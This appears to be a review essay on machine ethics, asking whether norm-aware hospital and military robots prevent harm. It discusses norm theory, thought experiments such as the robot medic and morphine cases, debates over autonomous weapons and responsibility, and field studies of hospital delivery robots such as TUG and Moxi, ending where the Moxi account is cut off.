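# Machine ethics for healthcare and military robots: can awareness of norms prevent harm?

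## What a norm-aware robot is and how it is meant to prevent harm

A norm-aware robot represents norms, or has learned them, and uses them when choosing what to do. A norm is a community's rule about what its members must, may or must not do in a given situation, which they expect each other to follow. In *SONAR*, Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad (2024) describe control software that enables a social robot to recognise norms, act on them and keep learning them as it deals with people. Researchers have proposed comparable designs for hospitals, nursing homes and battlefields. They argue that a robot will do less harm if it can take account of how its actions affect people.

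Healthcare and military robots vary in how much they decide. A hospital delivery robot carries medicines, laboratory samples or meals. A person loads it and names the destination, and the robot chooses the route, the speed and when to wait, speak or ask someone to move. A care robot in a nursing home or private flat reminds people to take their medicine and fetches things for them. It chooses when to approach, whether to repeat a reminder the person has dismissed, and when to call a nurse. Military transport robots carry supplies forward and bring wounded soldiers back. Some are remotely controlled, while others choose their own path. A military medical robot working alone would also have to choose which casualty to reach first. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

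Olson (2025) warns in *A Formal Theory of Norms* that healthcare and military robots "could even commit murder" because they have no understanding of how their actions affect human well-being. Murder requires an intention, which nobody needs to ascribe to a delivery robot, but a machine can still injure someone while doing exactly the job its programmers gave it. This literature discusses hospitals and armies together perhaps partly because of who funds it. The US Air Force sponsored Olson's research, and the US Navy's research office supported Malle and Scheutz's (2015) *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, which discusses both home care for the elderly and robots in military teams.

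Machine ethics studies how to make machines themselves behave ethically, including what a hospital porter robot should do when it meets an emergency in the corridor. Robot ethics usually concerns the people who build, sell and use the machines, and includes questions such as whether a hospital should replace its porters with robots. Winfield, Michael and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Ethics*, describe robot ethics as by far the larger branch. Some philosophers use "robot ethics" for both.

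### Why norms are hard for machines

Much of the thinking about norms in robots comes from the psychologist Bertram Malle and his collaborators. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that others follow it too. This demand distinguishes a norm, such as queuing for coffee, from a habit, such as putting milk in it, which people do not insist that others share.

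In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Malle speculates that people know more norms than words of their native language. A programmer cannot enter them all by hand, and most would be irrelevant at any given moment because the setting determines which norms apply. When Malle and his co-authors asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people mentioned were specific to one scene. They call this initial research, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentage. Before a robot can follow the right norm, it has to work out where it is, what is going on and who is present in what role.

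Norms also override one another and vary in strength, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". Malle and colleagues therefore suggest storing each norm with a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 optional and 1 prescribed, together with a measure of how uncertain that number is. In 2019 they judged that machines could not yet recognise the relations that define a setting, such as who is performing which action, in what role and in which room. Large models that take in images as well as text have since made that judgement out of date, at least for describing a scene, though picking the right norm for the scene is a separate task.

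Most robots have narrow jobs, which limits the norms they need to learn. Malle's care robot has to learn how to behave in a home for the elderly, but not in a kindergarten. A narrow job helps less in a hospital, where one delivery route can pass a waiting room, an isolation ward and a family that has just had bad news.

Moral competence is the ability to learn norms, reason with them, act on them and talk about them. Malle and Scheutz stress that a machine can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, it might judge people's conduct well but plan its own actions badly.

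### Safety features and kinds of ethical agent

Stopping before it hits someone does not make a robot norm-aware. The robot needs only a range sensor and a distance threshold to do this, and it responds to a patient the same way it responds to a pillar. Malle places such features at the bottom of the scale of machine morality, along with a clothes iron's automatic shut-off.

A norm-aware robot, for example, would stay out of a room where staff are resuscitating a patient. A robot could enter without touching anyone, obey every speed and distance limit, and still cause the patient's death by standing where the defibrillator has to go. It could not detect this danger from distance readings, so it needs to recognize what the people are doing and what they expect of anyone who comes to the door.

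Critics say that such machines are merely "safety plus", an ordinary safety envelope with extra cases. Winfield and colleagues answer with the example of a pedestrian who pulls a distracted child back from a hole in the pavement. The act keeps the child safe, but the intention behind it also makes it a moral act, and a robot's designers supply that intention. This argument settles, at most, what to call the robot. The important difference for preventing harm is that, unlike an emergency stop, the robot needs information about roles and expectations to stay out of the resuscitation room, and it can get that information wrong.

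*Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, by the philosopher James Moor (2009), draws finer distinctions. Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions help or harm people, whether or not anyone intended it. Moor's example is the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually safety, built into its design. A delivery robot with a bumper that cuts the motor would qualify. An explicit ethical agent processes ethical information about varied situations and works out what to do, even when principles conflict. Winfield and colleagues describe a laboratory robot that arguably fits this category. It guards a prisoner of war and, when attacked, uses a logic of forbidden, permitted and obligatory actions to choose between hitting back and holding off. Full ethical agents, such as normal adults, also have consciousness,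 intentionality and free will. A robot of this kind would be something like a nurse that consciously chose to do right by its patients, and nobody has built one.

Moor wanted the field to aim for explicit agents, since full agents were out of reach and implicit ones were "content with too little". But in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), he conceded that the line between implicit and explicit agents may be a matter of degree, and norm-aware robots support this. A robot that consults a written rule about emergencies is an explicit agent, but one that has learned to avoid emergencies from thousands of examples may contain no identifiable rule.

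### Where the norms come from

Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005), in *Artificial morality*, gave the field its standard division of design strategies. In a top-down design, people state the norms and engineers translate them into something the robot can apply. For the delivery robot, that might be a rule: if a resuscitation is under way, do not enter unless the team has asked for the cargo. In a bottom-up design the robot learns from examples or from trial and error, say from recordings of ward life that nurses have marked as acceptable or unacceptable. A hybrid design might learn from recordings what a resuscitation looks like and then apply the written rule. (Winfield and colleagues use "top-down" and "bottom-up" the other way round, which can confuse anyone reading across the literature.)

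Top-down robots are predictable, and engineers can prove things about them, but Olson sees their rigidity as the drawback. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) also warn, in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, that human knowledge is seldom detailed enough to code directly, so engineers may lose or distort some of it in translation.

Bottom-up systems adapt better. Delphi, for example, is a language model for moral judgement that learned from 1.7 million human annotations, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026). But a system that learns takes on whatever its examples contain, and attempts to verify it yield only probabilities that rest on strong assumptions, according to *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024). Malle adds that a robot cannot learn a norm by watching if keeping the norm means that something never happens, which is a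 problem in hospitals. For example, nobody wheels a trolley through a resuscitation, so the robot never sees a colleague shout at someone for doing it, and a person has to tell the robot about the norm.

*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) reports the criticism that some hybrids have both the rigidity of rules and the opacity of learning. Of the 48 ethical machines that Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed, most were top-down and slightly under a quarter were hybrids. That survey predates language-model robots, whose plans or actions come from a large model trained on text and often on images. The model absorbs norms from its training material, and developers can add written ones. *Principles2Plan* (2025) instead uses a language model to help a person turn a broad principle, such as beneficence, into rules for a particular planning problem, which saves much of the hand-coding.

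### Five steps, and one delivery

To prevent harm, a norm-aware robot must notice who is affected, find the norm that applies, settle conflicts between norms, act on the result, and explain itself or hand over to a person. Suppose a delivery robot is bringing a scheduled dose of antibiotic to a woman in bed 3 while a team works on a man in bed 4 whose heart has stopped.

The robot has to recognize that the people around bed 4 are treating someone in danger and that the woman in bed 3 is waiting for a drug. If its software classes the team as moving obstacles, it will look for a gap between them. Winfield and colleagues consider this perception difficult even in controlled surroundings, because risk depends on context: a frail person is in more danger than a fit one, and the presence of a nurse changes what a care robot ought to do.

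Then the robot has to work out which norm applies. Several people in uniform around a bed could also be on a ward round, in which case the robot should announce the delivery and wait for a signature. A robot that mistakes a resuscitation for a ward round will talk over the person leading it. The norm also depends on what the robot is carrying. If the resuscitation team had sent for the drug in its drawer, the robot should go straight in.

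Here the robot cannot both deliver on time and keep clear of an emergency. This is a norm conflict, a situation in which no available action satisfies every norm that applies. Olson lists three rules of thumb that designers use: prefer the most specific norm, the most recent one, or the one from the highest authority. Keeping clear of a resuscitation is more specific than punctuality, so the robot should wait. But if the pharmacy told it to hurry a minute ago, the most recent norm favors delivering on time, and Olson complains that designers apply these rules ad hoc. Malle and colleagues would instead have the robot add up the violations each action involves, weighting stronger norms and longer breaches more heavily, and choose the action with the lowest total. This method always gives an answer, but the answer is only as good as the weights. Some cases are harder still, such as that of a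 robot medic whose patient begs for pain relief when no doctor can be reached.

Acting on the result is a separate ability. Malle and Scheutz observe that young children can spot broken rules that they still struggle to fit into their own plans. Similarly, a robot can correctly decide to wait but do so in a doorway, where it blocks the defibrillator. An ethical governor is a software module that works at this stage. It checks each action a robot proposes and blocks those that break a norm, but this does not provide the robot with a good alternative.

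Finally, suppose the robot waits in the right place but tells nobody. The antibiotic stays in its drawer and the woman in bed 3 misses her dose, so the harm has only shifted from one patient to another. The robot should message a nurse who is free, with the reason for the delay and the time the dose is due, so that a person can take over.

A failure at any one of these five steps is enough to let the harm happen, unless someone such as a nurse intervenes. If each step succeeded 95 times in 100, independently of the others, all five would succeed only about 77 times in 100. Real steps are not independent, but a good result on one step, such as choosing the right norm from a written description, is still only weak evidence that awareness of norms prevents harm.

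### The norms of a weapon

An autonomous weapon would go through the same steps with different norms, mainly from the law of war and military orders.

Distinction is the rule that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. A weapon that applied it would have to tell a soldier from a farmer carrying a tool. It would also have to recognise soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, because the law protects them too.

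Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. It applies even when the target is lawful, and it requires comparing harm with advantage, which have no common unit.

Rules of engagement are orders on when and how a force may use its weapons. They change from one mission to the next and can be stricter than the law, for instance by requiring a commander's permission to fire near a hospital.

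A weapon's norms are easier to list than a delivery robot's, because many of the delivery robot's norms have never been written down. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that the law does not cover most questions of everyday morality but can supply usable restrictions for lethal weapons. Applying the norms is harder for a weapon, however, because an enemy has good reason to disguise soldiers as civilians, whereas a hospital does not disguise its emergencies.

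### What the evidence can show

A direct test of whether awareness of norms prevents harm would be to run the same robots with and without norms in real wards and count the harms. Most of the available evidence is less direct. Arguments and thought experiments can show that the idea makes sense and reveal conflicts that a designer has overlooked, but they cannot show how often those conflicts arise. Field observation shows which harms occur, but it reveals little about whether norms would prevent them if the observed robots have no norms. In 2019, Winfield and colleagues knew of no explicitly ethical machine in real-world use.

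Prototypes show that a machine can carry out some of the steps under conditions its builders chose. Winfield and colleagues counted five such demonstrations, all in the laboratory and with very limited ethics. Simulation allows thousands of runs, including ones too dangerous to stage, but the simulated robot may start with facts that a real one would have to perceive, such as that a person is hurt. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a stated property in every case the model covers. This assumes the specification is correct, and it cannot rule out that the robot's camera will mistake a resuscitation for a ward round.

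A benchmark tests many systems on the same questions, so it needs an answer key. Tolmeijer and colleagues find a problem with each possible source of answers: lay opinion varies between cultures, experts in ethics disagree, and the law leaves gaps. Experiments with people show what patients, nurses or soldiers expect of a robot and whom they blame when it fails, but they don't measure whether the robot reduces harm. More than half of the publications in the 2020 survey offered no evaluation or only an informal one, and only about a quarter of the systems involved a robot, real or simulated.

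## Thought cases and the arguments drawn from them

Much of the argument for norm-aware robots starts from invented situations in which a robot without norms does something no decent person would do. One of the most detailed comes from a project that the US Office of Naval Research began funding in 2014. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, led the project. His partners included Malle at Brown University and Selmer Bringsjord, who works on logics for machine reasoning at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute.

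### The robot medic

*Teaching robots right from wrong* (2014), the project's announcement, describes a robot medic on a battlefield, under orders to take urgently needed medicine to a nearby field hospital. On the way it comes across a Marine with a fractured leg and must decide whether to interrupt the delivery to help him. If it stops, it examines him and finds internal bleeding in his thigh that could kill him unless it applies traction, a steady pull that straightens the leg. Traction will cause him intense pain, so the robot must also decide whether it may hurt him for his own good.

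The announcement leaves both questions open. A robot without norms would not face either one. It has a destination and a map, and the Marine is an object in its path, so it would steer around him, deliver the medicine on time, and log a successful trip. Ordinary safety features would not save him, and one might make things worse. Robots that work close to people often have a limit on the force they may apply to a person. If the robot did stop to help, pulling hard on a broken thigh could exceed that limit and cause it to let go.

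A robot with norms faces two conflicts, and the one about pain is easier to resolve. Clinicians routinely hurt people when a treatment requires it and the patient agrees, and the robot can ask the Marine for consent. If he is unconscious, emergency care normally goes ahead without it. If the robot refuses to treat him because it must never cause pain, its norm is badly stated and its designers need to correct it. That is a smaller job than giving the robot the ability to reason more deeply.

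The order to deliver the medicine also conflicts with the duty to help the wounded. This conflict is harder to resolve, because there are presumably wounded people at the hospital too. A few facts would settle most versions of the case: how long the patients at the hospital can wait, how long traction takes, whether a human medic is nearby, and whether the radio works. If traction takes ten minutes and the patients can wait an hour, the robot should stop. If they can wait only five minutes and a medic is close, the robot should call the medic and drive on. A dilemma remains only if neither the Marine nor the patients can wait and nobody else can come, and people would disagree about what to do then.

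Gathering the facts can itself be dangerous. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz imagines a military transport vehicle carrying wounded soldiers. Other soldiers, missing behind enemy lines, call it to pick them up. It refuses in order to protect its passengers, and the missing soldiers may die. It could have first scouted the enemy's strength, but that detour would have put its passengers at risk.

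The project planned to study how people handle such choices, turn the findings into formal models, build the models into a robot's control software and test the result on people. Bringsjord proposed that every decision the robot makes should pass through a very fast ethical check, and that slower reasoning should start only if the check raises a flag. The project's page at Tufts University, *Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots*, describes a level above the fast check that combines deduction with analogy, and more deliberate levels above that. If the fast check does not flag a man lying beside the track, the medic's slower reasoning never begins. Scheutz deliberately leaves out of the argument how a robot would perceive that a situation is morally charged.

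### Morphine and the lift

In an interview with Brown University about the same project, Malle described a medical robot that cannot reach the supervising doctor when a cancer patient begs for more morphine. A doctor must approve the dose because too much morphine can stop a patient's breathing, and the robot may not know what else the patient has taken. A robot without norms would either dispense whatever the patient requests, which could be fatal, or keep to the schedule and do nothing more, which would leave the patient in agony with nobody on the way. Researchers have since used robot nurses in experiments on what people expect of machines.

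*Feats without Heroes* (Scheutz and Arnold, 2016) describes a resident of an elder-care home who is writhing in pain and asks for a painkiller a few hours early. The physician has left for a family emergency and will be back in two hours. She has told the robot that an early dose will do no harm, but she has not authorised the robot or the nurse on duty to give it. Because the early dose poses no medical danger, the only question left is who has the authority to act.

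Scheutz and Arnold propose to write a norm in this form:

C → (¬) {O, P} {α, σ}

In a context C, the robot has (or, with the negation sign, does not have) an obligation O or a permission P, which concerns either an action α or a state of affairs σ. The distinction between actions and states is useful here because the robot is obliged to bring about a state, that the resident is not in agony, but lacks permission for one action, dispensing the drug. There is usually more than one way to reach a state, so the robot can first try helping the resident into a better position, talking to them, or getting the nurse to track down another doctor. If all of that fails, the robot needs a ranking of the norms that someone has already made. Scheutz and Arnold allow that relief from agony may outweigh the protocol, but say plainly that their format does not determine the ranking.

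The lift case comes from the roboticist AJung Moon, whose work Malle mentions in his article for Robohub. A robot needs the lift to deliver a package, and a person wants to use it too. Simple rules go wrong here even though no life is at stake. A robot that always gives way could wait for hours at a busy lift, while one that follows first come, first served would keep a man on crutches waiting so that it could deliver linen. Most people would probably want a robot carrying blood for an operation to go first, but they would have to know what it was carrying. The norm may also differ between a hospital and an office block. Moon was developing a method for identifying a particular group's norms so that engineers could program robots to follow them.

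### The argument from an open world

Scheutz draws a general argument from cases like these. In outline it runs as follows.

1. Robots that make their own decisions are moving into settings where things happen that no designer foresaw.
2. In such settings any everyday decision can turn into one where every option, including doing nothing, may harm someone.
3. Decision software that takes no account of norms cannot pick out the option that does least harm.
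4. A ban on autonomous robots is not realistic.
5. So the only way to minimise harm is to build robots that detect and resolve morally charged situations much as people do.

He supports the claim about unforeseen events with examples of small accidents, which he calls hypothetical but not unlikely. A robot vacuum cleaner starts up with a cat on its back, and the cat jumps off and sprains its ankle. In a warehouse, a safety feature causes the injury. A robot stops abruptly because its sensors have detected a worker nearby, and the worker, who was about to dash past, runs into it.

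Scheutz argues that software without norms is not enough by imagining an engineer who tries to patch it. The robot has a rule, "in situation S, do A", but A is wrong in S. The engineer adds a list of forbidden actions, so the robot stands still, which may also be wrong. The engineer then forbids standing still. When every action in a situation is forbidden, the robot chooses by expected utility, roughly the chance that an action succeeds times its benefit, minus its cost. But the cost may be measured in units such as battery charge. The engineer adds a moral cost to the calculation, but battery charge can still change the robot's choice. The robot carries a badly wounded person to hospital under one set of energy costs but only calls for help and waits under another.

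This shows that a list of prohibitions is not enough, but it is less clear that the robot needs human-like reasoning. An engineer could rank harm to people above energy use, whatever the amounts, and the robot would then carry the wounded person. However, almost any movement carries some tiny risk of harm, so a robot that could never trade that risk against anything else might never move. Engineers do have compromises between strict ranking and unrestricted trade-offs.

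The claims that unforeseen events will be common and that a ban is unrealistic are empirical, and Scheutz offers no counts for the first. The conclusion also goes further than the premises. If no list of safety rules written in advance can cover every situation, no list of norms can either. Bringsjord accepts this and wants robots to reason on the spot because "no finite rule set" can cover every scenario. It is also an empirical question whether a machine does less harm by reasoning about a new situation than by stopping and calling for help, and the answer probably differs between a corridor and a battlefield.

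### The argument from what people expect

In *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, Malle and Scheutz (2014) argue that any robot that works with people, looks after them or helps them must have moral competence. Malle points out that people rely on norms to know how to act, who does which job and what to expect of one another. He argues that a robot that knew the norms could predict people much more easily, and people could predict the robot. He suspects that people might let robots look after their toddlers or elderly parents only then. In the Brown interview, he said that "keeping robots amoral would simply be unethical" and described the alternative to moral competence as a robot that cares for your sick mother with no idea of politeness, respect or autonomy.

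The argument works only if people hold a robot to the norms of its role, as they would a nurse. That is an empirical claim, and it may not be true of every role. Someone may feel hurt when a care robot talks over them but not mind when a floor-cleaning robot does.

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) object to the related argument that moral machines would win the public's trust. They say that we feel betrayed when a person lets us down but only disappointed when an object does, so we rely on machines rather than trust them. They also find it inconsistent to argue that robots need morals because nobody can predict them and then ask the public to trust them. Both are fair objections to the argument about trust, but they are weaker against Malle's argument, because a patient can suffer from a robot's rudeness or neglect without ever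 having trusted it.

### The comparison with soldiers

Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposes in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that autonomous weapons could behave more ethically on the battlefield than human soldiers do. If they did, even imperfectly, fewer civilians would die. Arkin gives several reasons why they might. A machine has no right of self-defence, so it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot, and a commander can sacrifice it to protect civilians. It may have better sensors, and it can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. Designers can leave out anger and frustration. A machine that works alongside soldiers could also report their crimes.

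For the human side of the comparison, Arkin uses a US Army mental health survey of troops in Iraq, reported in November 2006. About 10% of soldiers and Marines said they had mistreated non-combatants, by needlessly damaging property or needlessly hitting or kicking someone. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines thought that troops owed non-combatants dignity and respect.

These numbers support the premise that soldiers under stress fall well short of the norms. But they come from one war, people may under-report their own misconduct, and the numbers do not measure unlawful killing, which is the harm an autonomous weapon would have to reduce. Most importantly, comparing soldiers with machines requires knowing how often a machine would mistake a civilian for a fighter or fail to recognise a surrender, which no survey of soldiers can show. A machine without anger also lacks whatever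 leads some soldiers to refuse an unlawful order. Some of the benefit does not require a weapon, since an unarmed robot with a camera could also report crimes.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that nobody can call a machine morally better without a standard of moral truth to judge it by. Arkin can answer this objection for military robots by using the law of war, a public standard that soldiers already have to meet, without settling what morality ultimately is. His thesis is best read as a conditional, and whether its condition holds is an empirical question. He went on to design software meant to satisfy that condition, but its critics doubt that anyone can turn the law into code. Arkin himself raises other worries, including that armies with robots might go to war more readily.

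### Safe machines, and fewer places for them

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins examine the usual reasons for building moral machines and argue that none of them is adequate. Their central distinction is between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role in it. A therapy dog works among frail people, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that monitors emergency calls and alerts the operator to a possible heart attack, is involved in life-and-death situations, but the operator makes the decision.

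Engineers already know how to prevent harm, they say. Lawnmowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and people do not use chainsaws in nurseries. In their view, machine ethicists really want safe robots, and calling a robot "moral" invites people to believe that it cares about them. They argue that a robot with morals could also be a nuisance or worse. If an elderly man asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine, it is unclear whether a good robot would bring it or refuse. They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

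Formosa and Ryan give the best reply in *Making Moral Machines*. They agree that a toaster needs only to be safe, but they describe three kinds of situation in which safety is not enough. In the first, doing nothing lets harm happen, as when a robot that would not push someone into a river also fails to pull them out. In the second, the robot has to weigh one person's safety against another's, as a triage robot with too little medicine would. In the third, safety conflicts with something else that matters, such as a patient's right to refuse a drug. They add the condition that handing the decision to a person must be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

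Much of the dispute depends on whether the robot can consult a human in time, which is largely an empirical question. The robot medic cannot if the radio is dead and no one is near. In Scheutz and Arnold's morphine case it may be able to, because a nurse on duty can at least look for another doctor. At the lift, the robot could ask the person waiting. Formosa and Ryan rely heavily on self-driving cars, where a crash leaves no time to consult anyone, and they suggest that a human may need to stay involved in the decision when weapons are designed to kill people. Their defence of moral machines therefore supports a triage robot more strongly than it supports Arkin's weapons.

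Van Wynsberghe and Robbins count the robot ethicist Amanda Sharkey among those who would rather have safe machines than moral ones. She argues for keeping robots out of situations that demand moral competence, meaning ambiguous situations that require understanding the people involved and have no single correct answer. For example, a robot that minds children has to judge when to praise and when to forbid, and one that cares for an old person has to understand what that person needs. The systems she reviewed could not do this outside one narrow task, and she thought robots were unlikely to learn soon. She also fears that people who call a machine ethical will hand it responsibility that belongs to them. She accepts that robots can give people things they would otherwise go without, and wants limits on their roles rather than a general ban.

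Sharkey's view of what robots can understand is an empirical premise that she formed before large language models. Current models can discuss what is owed to the people in a scene, which weakens the premise but doesn't show that a robot would act well on the ward. Scheutz's argument raises another difficulty, because if any ordinary errand can become morally charged, nobody can sort the situations in advance. A delivery robot that only carries linen may still be the first to find a patient on the floor. Sharkey could answer that such a robot needs only to stop and raise the alarm. That is a good answer where staff are close by, but the robot must still be able to tell a fallen patient from a dropped blanket.

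In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) argues that machines are unlikely to reach full moral competence, partly because people learn from moral examples through a shared form of life. But he thinks limited systems may work in restricted areas of public morality, where sensitivity to the particular case matters less. Such systems seem better suited to applying rules about who may dispense a drug than to deciding how to comfort someone who is dying.

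### Who would answer for it

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, raises an objection that would stand even if the machines worked well. He imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. If a human pilot did this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow considers holding the designers and programmers, the commanding officer or the machine responsible, and finds none of these options satisfactory. He argues that fighting a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

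The machine is too independent for its actions to count as its commander's, and too unlike a person for blame to mean anything to it. Better norms do not help with this problem, and they may make it worse if they lead the commander to leave more decisions to the machine.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree that someone must be responsible, and suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance, like signing a blank cheque. This would give a court someone to try, but the blame might not be fair, because a person can volunteer to take the blame for an act without being at fault for it. The proposal is more convincing if the person who signs has seen the test results and can stop the weapon from being deployed. That person would then be at fault for taking a known risk, which armies already hold officers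 accountable for.

Formosa and Ryan treat the responsibility gap as a practical problem. Regulators can make owners or manufacturers liable, much as the law holds a dog's owner responsible for a bite, and compulsory insurance can pay the victims. They concede that some people will still want to see an individual punished. Compensation and a corrected robot may be most of what an injured hospital patient needs, but much more is plainly needed after a massacre. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further, rejecting Sparrow's argument and holding that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle.

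Sparrow's premise about just war is moral, so casualty counts could not refute it. A weapon might kill half as many civilians as human soldiers do and still fail his test. His claim that no commander could fairly be blamed is partly empirical, because it depends on how well testing can predict what the weapon will do. Sparrow later reassessed the case against these weapons in *Robots and respect* (2016). Formosa and Ryan cite him for a different objection, that using such weapons expresses disrespect for the enemy's humanity.

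### What the cases leave out

Arnold and Scheutz, researchers behind the robot medic, wanted the field to go "beyond moral dilemmas" to the wider ethical landscape of human-robot interaction, as they put it in the title of a 2017 paper that Tufts University lists among the project's results. They had already noted that, within a robot's intended role, the best action may often be to do the expected task. They also complained that too much discussion, including the stories about robot heroes and saints, dwells on what kind of agent the robot is, when designers need to know which action it should take and why.

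Whoever writes an invented case supplies the robot with facts, such as that the medic's patient is bleeding inside the thigh or that the care robot's early dose is harmless. The writer also chooses the words that describe the robot's actions. Scheutz and Arnold point out that a moral verdict may change depending on whether a robot's software classes an action as "contacting with force", "hitting" or "assaulting". The phrase "applies traction" already classifies the medic's action, which a real robot would have to do itself.

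The author also decides which facts of a case are fixed. In the morphine case, the only doctor is away for two hours and the robot must decide what to do. A hospital manager would ask why no one was on call. A second doctor on the rota might prevent more suffering than any amount of moral reasoning in the robot, but the case lets only the robot's choice vary.

Authors also pick situations in which norms collide, because those are the interesting ones. A robot that settled every published dilemma correctly might still do most of its harm in ordinary ways, such as blocking doorways. The lift case is the least interesting of the three and probably the most frequent. An observer in a hospital could count how often a robot and a person need the same lift, and record who waits.

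## Field studies of delivery robots in hospitals

Researchers have been observing delivery robots at work in hospitals for almost two decades, though nobody seems to have published a count of who waits at the lifts. They mostly describe problems less dramatic than the robot medic's dilemma, such as a robot that talks at the wrong moment, stops in the wrong place or does not arrive.

### One robot, two kinds of ward

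*Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) is an ethnographic study of a hospital that used TUG, a box-like robot that finds its own way through corridors and lifts and announces its arrival aloud. Mutlu and Forlizzi gathered accounts and observations of people at work and drew their categories from that material rather than testing a hypothesis. The post-partum units, where women recover after giving birth, made the robot part of their routine, but the medical units resisted it.

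Workload explains much of the difference between units. Boinot's summary of the study, *A robot as a co-worker?* (2010), describes an oncology unit where staff often had to interrupt their work to take a patient to the operating room. TUG came at fixed hours and needed someone to load it, so the linen went uncollected when everyone was busy. The post-natal unit had fewer emergencies, and a maintenance worker was always there to load the robot. Staff in the medical units felt that the robot took more effort than it saved.

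The robot's behavior around people made things worse. It announced itself whether or not anyone was free to listen. The blog post *How do people react to a robot colleague?* quotes a member of the nursing staff who shouted at it, "Can't you see I'm on the phone?", and threatened to kick it in the camera. Another complained that staff stand aside for patients while the robot "just barrels right on", and some people did kick it. On the post-natal ward, however, one worker called the same robot "my buddy".

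*Assistive robotic systems in nursing care*, a 2023 review by Ohneberg, Stöbich and colleagues, reports that equipment left in the medical unit got in the TUG robot's way and led to collisions with staff, patients or visitors. Nurses in both kinds of unit objected when the robot stopped in a corridor for several minutes, because they feared it might block the way in an emergency. The review mentions no case in which TUG actually held up an emergency team.

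The robot was the same everywhere, so its design alone cannot explain why one unit liked it and another did not. But the units differed in their patients, workload, clutter and staffing all at once, and the study cannot show how much more polite behavior by the robot would have reduced the resistance. It also covered only one hospital. Ethnography is good at revealing what bothers people and why, but it does not measure how often interruptions lead to wrong doses. Aethon, which makes TUG, used the findings to improve the robot, according to *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

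### Safe robots that get in the way

By 2016, a new hospital of the University of California, San Francisco had 27 TUG delivery robots. Gold (2016) reports in *R2D2's next assignment* that they made more than 157,000 trips in a year, or about 16 per robot per day. They had little contact with patients, because staff collected the goods in the hallway and took them to the bedside. When a visitor stepped in front of one, it stopped two feet away. But Mardi Thompson, a nurse in neonatal intensive care, had seen TUGs hit computers, glass doors and each other.

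Thompson also described two TUGs stuck near the nurses' station, each waiting for the other to pass. Giving way is normally considerate, but the robots also needed a tie-breaking rule, such as priority for the more urgent load.

Stopping caused more trouble in the basement of a Danish hospital, where robots towed heavy carts for the kitchen. For *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals*, Tornbjerg and Kanstrup (2021) interviewed 26 employees and observed two of the robots. The robots stopped whenever their sensors detected a person or object too close, which happened often in the narrow hallways. If someone had left a box in the way, a robot might stand there until its battery ran down. Eight of the 16 kitchen workers interviewed had gone back to doing the robots' tasks themselves. Porters, who gained nothing from the robots and had to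 move slowly behind them, switched them off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them.

The safety feature probably prevented collisions, but it also caused the robots to block the hallway. They could not tell a harmless place to stop from a bad one.

### Moxi's record

Moxi is a newer robot from Diligent Robotics, a company in Austin, Texas. It stands five feet tall, weighs 300 pounds, and has storage compartments, glowing eyes and one arm for opening doors and pressing lift buttons. The company says nearly 100 robots have completed over 1.25 million tasks in more than 25 hospital facilities, figures that Nurse.org repeats in *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*. *Human–Robot Interaction in Indoor Mobile Robotics*, a 2026 review, reports more than 500,000 deliveries in over 30 hospitals. The two counts may date from different times, and not every task is necessarily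 a delivery. Both indicate heavy use, but they may not distinguish deliveries that went smoothly from those where a nurse had to help the robot at the lift.

Diligent credits its Moxi robot with saving staff at two Illinois hospitals almost 9,500 hours in ten months, or about 31 hours a day across both hospitals (company case study, reported in Robinson, 2024). This is a net saving only if the company subtracted the time staff spent loading the robot and helping it when it got stuck.

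*Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (Georgadarellis, Benjamin and colleagues, 2026) summarises early pilots, which had encouraging but thin results. In a pilot across three teaching facilities, one site increased its average deliveries significantly over four weeks and reached 100% agreement between patients' fall-risk signs and their electronic records. Correct signs may well prevent falls, but that figure does not measure falls. In another pilot, Moxi delivered medication four times faster than before, but the earlier speed was an anecdotal estimate by staff.

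The best-documented failure is at MultiCare, a 13-hospital system in Washington State that began using Moxi robots in 2023. Nurses were meant to assign errands on an iPad and carry on caring for patients (Seattle Met, 2023). At the peak, 14 robots worked in five hospitals. Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* reports that the programme ended in July 2024 at Good Samaritan Hospital and in August 2025 at Tacoma General, while Nurse.org reports that it ended in early 2025.

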